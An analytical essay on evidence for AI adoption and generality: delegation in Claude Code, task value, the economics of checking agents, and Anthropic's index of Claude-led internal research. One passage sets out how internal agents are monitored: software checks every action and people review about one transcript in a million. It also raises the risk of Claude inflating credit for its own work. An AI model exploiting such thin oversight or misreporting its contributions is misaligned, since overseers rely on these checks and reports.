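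The June edition measures delegation more directly. Anthropic's software rated each session from 1 to 5 by how much was left for Claude to decide. A translation scores low because the original text largely determines the result, while a website scores high. People left more to Claude in Claude Code than in Anthropic's other two products, a chatbot and an agent called Cowork, even when they wanted the same kind of output. A blog post took a median of 13 exchanges in the chatbot or Cowork, but a single human request in Claude Code.

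People delegate more to Claude Code than to the chatbot, and most of the difference seems to come from the product, or from the kind of person who chooses it, rather than from a better model. Claude Code sessions run on Anthropic's most capable models much more often than chatbot sessions do, but when Anthropic compared only sessions that used the mid-range model Sonnet, the gap in delegation was still 0.26 points, against 0.37 points overall. A company that moved its staff from the chatbot to Claude Code might see delegation rise sharply with the same model.

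People also stay more involved in better-paid work. In conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in conversations about the lowest-paid third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic reads this as a sign that AI assists people in the most valuable work more than it replaces them, though it could also mean that these tasks are longer.

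A firm's decision not to check an agent's work is stronger evidence of trust when mistakes cost more. In the invented example, checking costs $3 and limits the loss from a failure to $10. At a success rate of 70%, skipping the check saves money only if an uncaught failure costs less than $20. At 99%, that limit rises to $310. A firm that lets an agent publish routine social media posts unchecked may not mind the occasional bad one, but if it lets an agent pay suppliers unchecked, it must believe that the agent almost never gets the amount wrong.

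The most useful adoption data would cover unchecked work in which mistakes have serious consequences, but public data rarely record how serious a mistake would be. Anthropic measured something related, the value of each task, in a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. It estimated this value by comparing the task with freelance job postings. The value of the typical task rose by about 25% over the seven months, and it rose in almost every kind of work. This broad increase is more interesting than a larger rise in one kind of work would be, because improvement in a single specialty couldn't have caused it. But users were also learning what they could ask for, so the increase may not be due to the models alone.

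#### Jobs that nobody prepared the system for

On Chollet's view, success in jobs that developers train for, such as coding and spreadsheets, is weak evidence of general intelligence. The evidence would be stronger if a standard model, with no special training or custom harness, did well at work its developer had never thought about, such as planning a botanical garden's crop rotation or sorting out a choir's copyright permissions.

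Sales figures can't show how general an agent's abilities are, because they don't record how much preparation each success required. A bank may spend a year writing instructions, cleaning its data and adjusting the harness before an agent can handle its loan files. The bank counts as an adopter, even though much of the agent's success depends on the skill of the people who set it up.

A firm that tries ordinary models on its own work and publishes the result avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 attempt in which Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Epoch is one small research organization with high standards, and a model that falls short of them may still be useful. But Epoch had less reason than a vendor to want good results, and it knows its own work better than an outside grader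 would.

### AI research that Claude leads

The most dramatic adoption figures come from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside these companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic has since published an index of how much of its research and development Claude performs.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to follow how far AI is building the next version of itself. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it can do most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the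 work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains how Anthropic arrived at these numbers in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026):

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026.
2. It grouped them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
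3. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions two weaknesses in the measurement that Anthropic acknowledges: the industry has no standard method for it, and having AI evaluate AI's work is risky. If Claude tends to give itself too much credit, using a second copy of Claude as the evaluator won't help much, because it would share the tendency. A constant bias would inflate the 26% more than it would distort the trend. Since the measured share rose from nearly nothing to a quarter of the work, something substantial must have changed.

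The change could have happened without a sudden leap in ability, because the scale is divided into levels. If Claude could do 80% of the typical task from a general request in February, and a task counts as "led" at 85%, then an improvement of five points could move a large share of the work into that level at once. The levels also depend on how people use the agents. A team that stopped dictating each step would move its work from "collaborates" toward "leads" even with the same model, provided the model could already manage without those instructions.

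People review very little of this work for safety. About 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time in August, and software checked every action before it went ahead. A second program, which reviews finished work, flagged one or two transcripts per thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week, and people looked at about 50 of those. Through this review, people see about one transcript in a million at most. However, the monitors check for dangerous actions, not mistakes in the research, and staff still supervise the results in the ordinary way. The low rate of safety review therefore does not show that agents are doing high-stakes work unchecked, which would be good evidence of reliability.

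#### More code than research

Anthropic's engineers produce about eight times as much code as they used to, though The Decoder reports that the real gain in productivity is unclear. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* explains that code review has become the bottleneck because people still do it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up nearly all the time.

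Kwa discusses how much extra research the extra code could represent. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on everything else, and every project needs the two in fixed proportion. Even if coding took no time, they could do at most twice as many projects and so write at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code doesn't fit these assumptions, so researchers must now be writing more code for each project, perhaps by running more experiments or building tools they would once have done without. That is useful, but each additional piece of code is probably worth less than the earlier ones.

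Employees' estimates of their own productivity aren't much help. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, those who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with the model Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally fast. In May, METR (2026) had also concluded that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

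For the company as a whole, METR attributed around 80% of the roughly twofold speedup in the improvement of the company's models to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be true. If AI made half of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the other half alone, the whole would go a little under twice as fast. However, the polls compare working with AI to working without it, while METR compares the company's pace with its pace in earlier years, when staff already used AI.

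METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he also agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

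These results matter a great deal for how fast AI will improve, but they are weaker evidence of how general it is. AI research consists largely of coding and experiments whose results a computer can score, and Anthropic has a strong incentive to make Claude good at this work. Its staff are also unusually good at using AI, and they can change the model or the harness when something doesn't work. The same index would be better evidence of generality if a hospital or a shipping company compiled it, using a model that nobody had adapted to its work.
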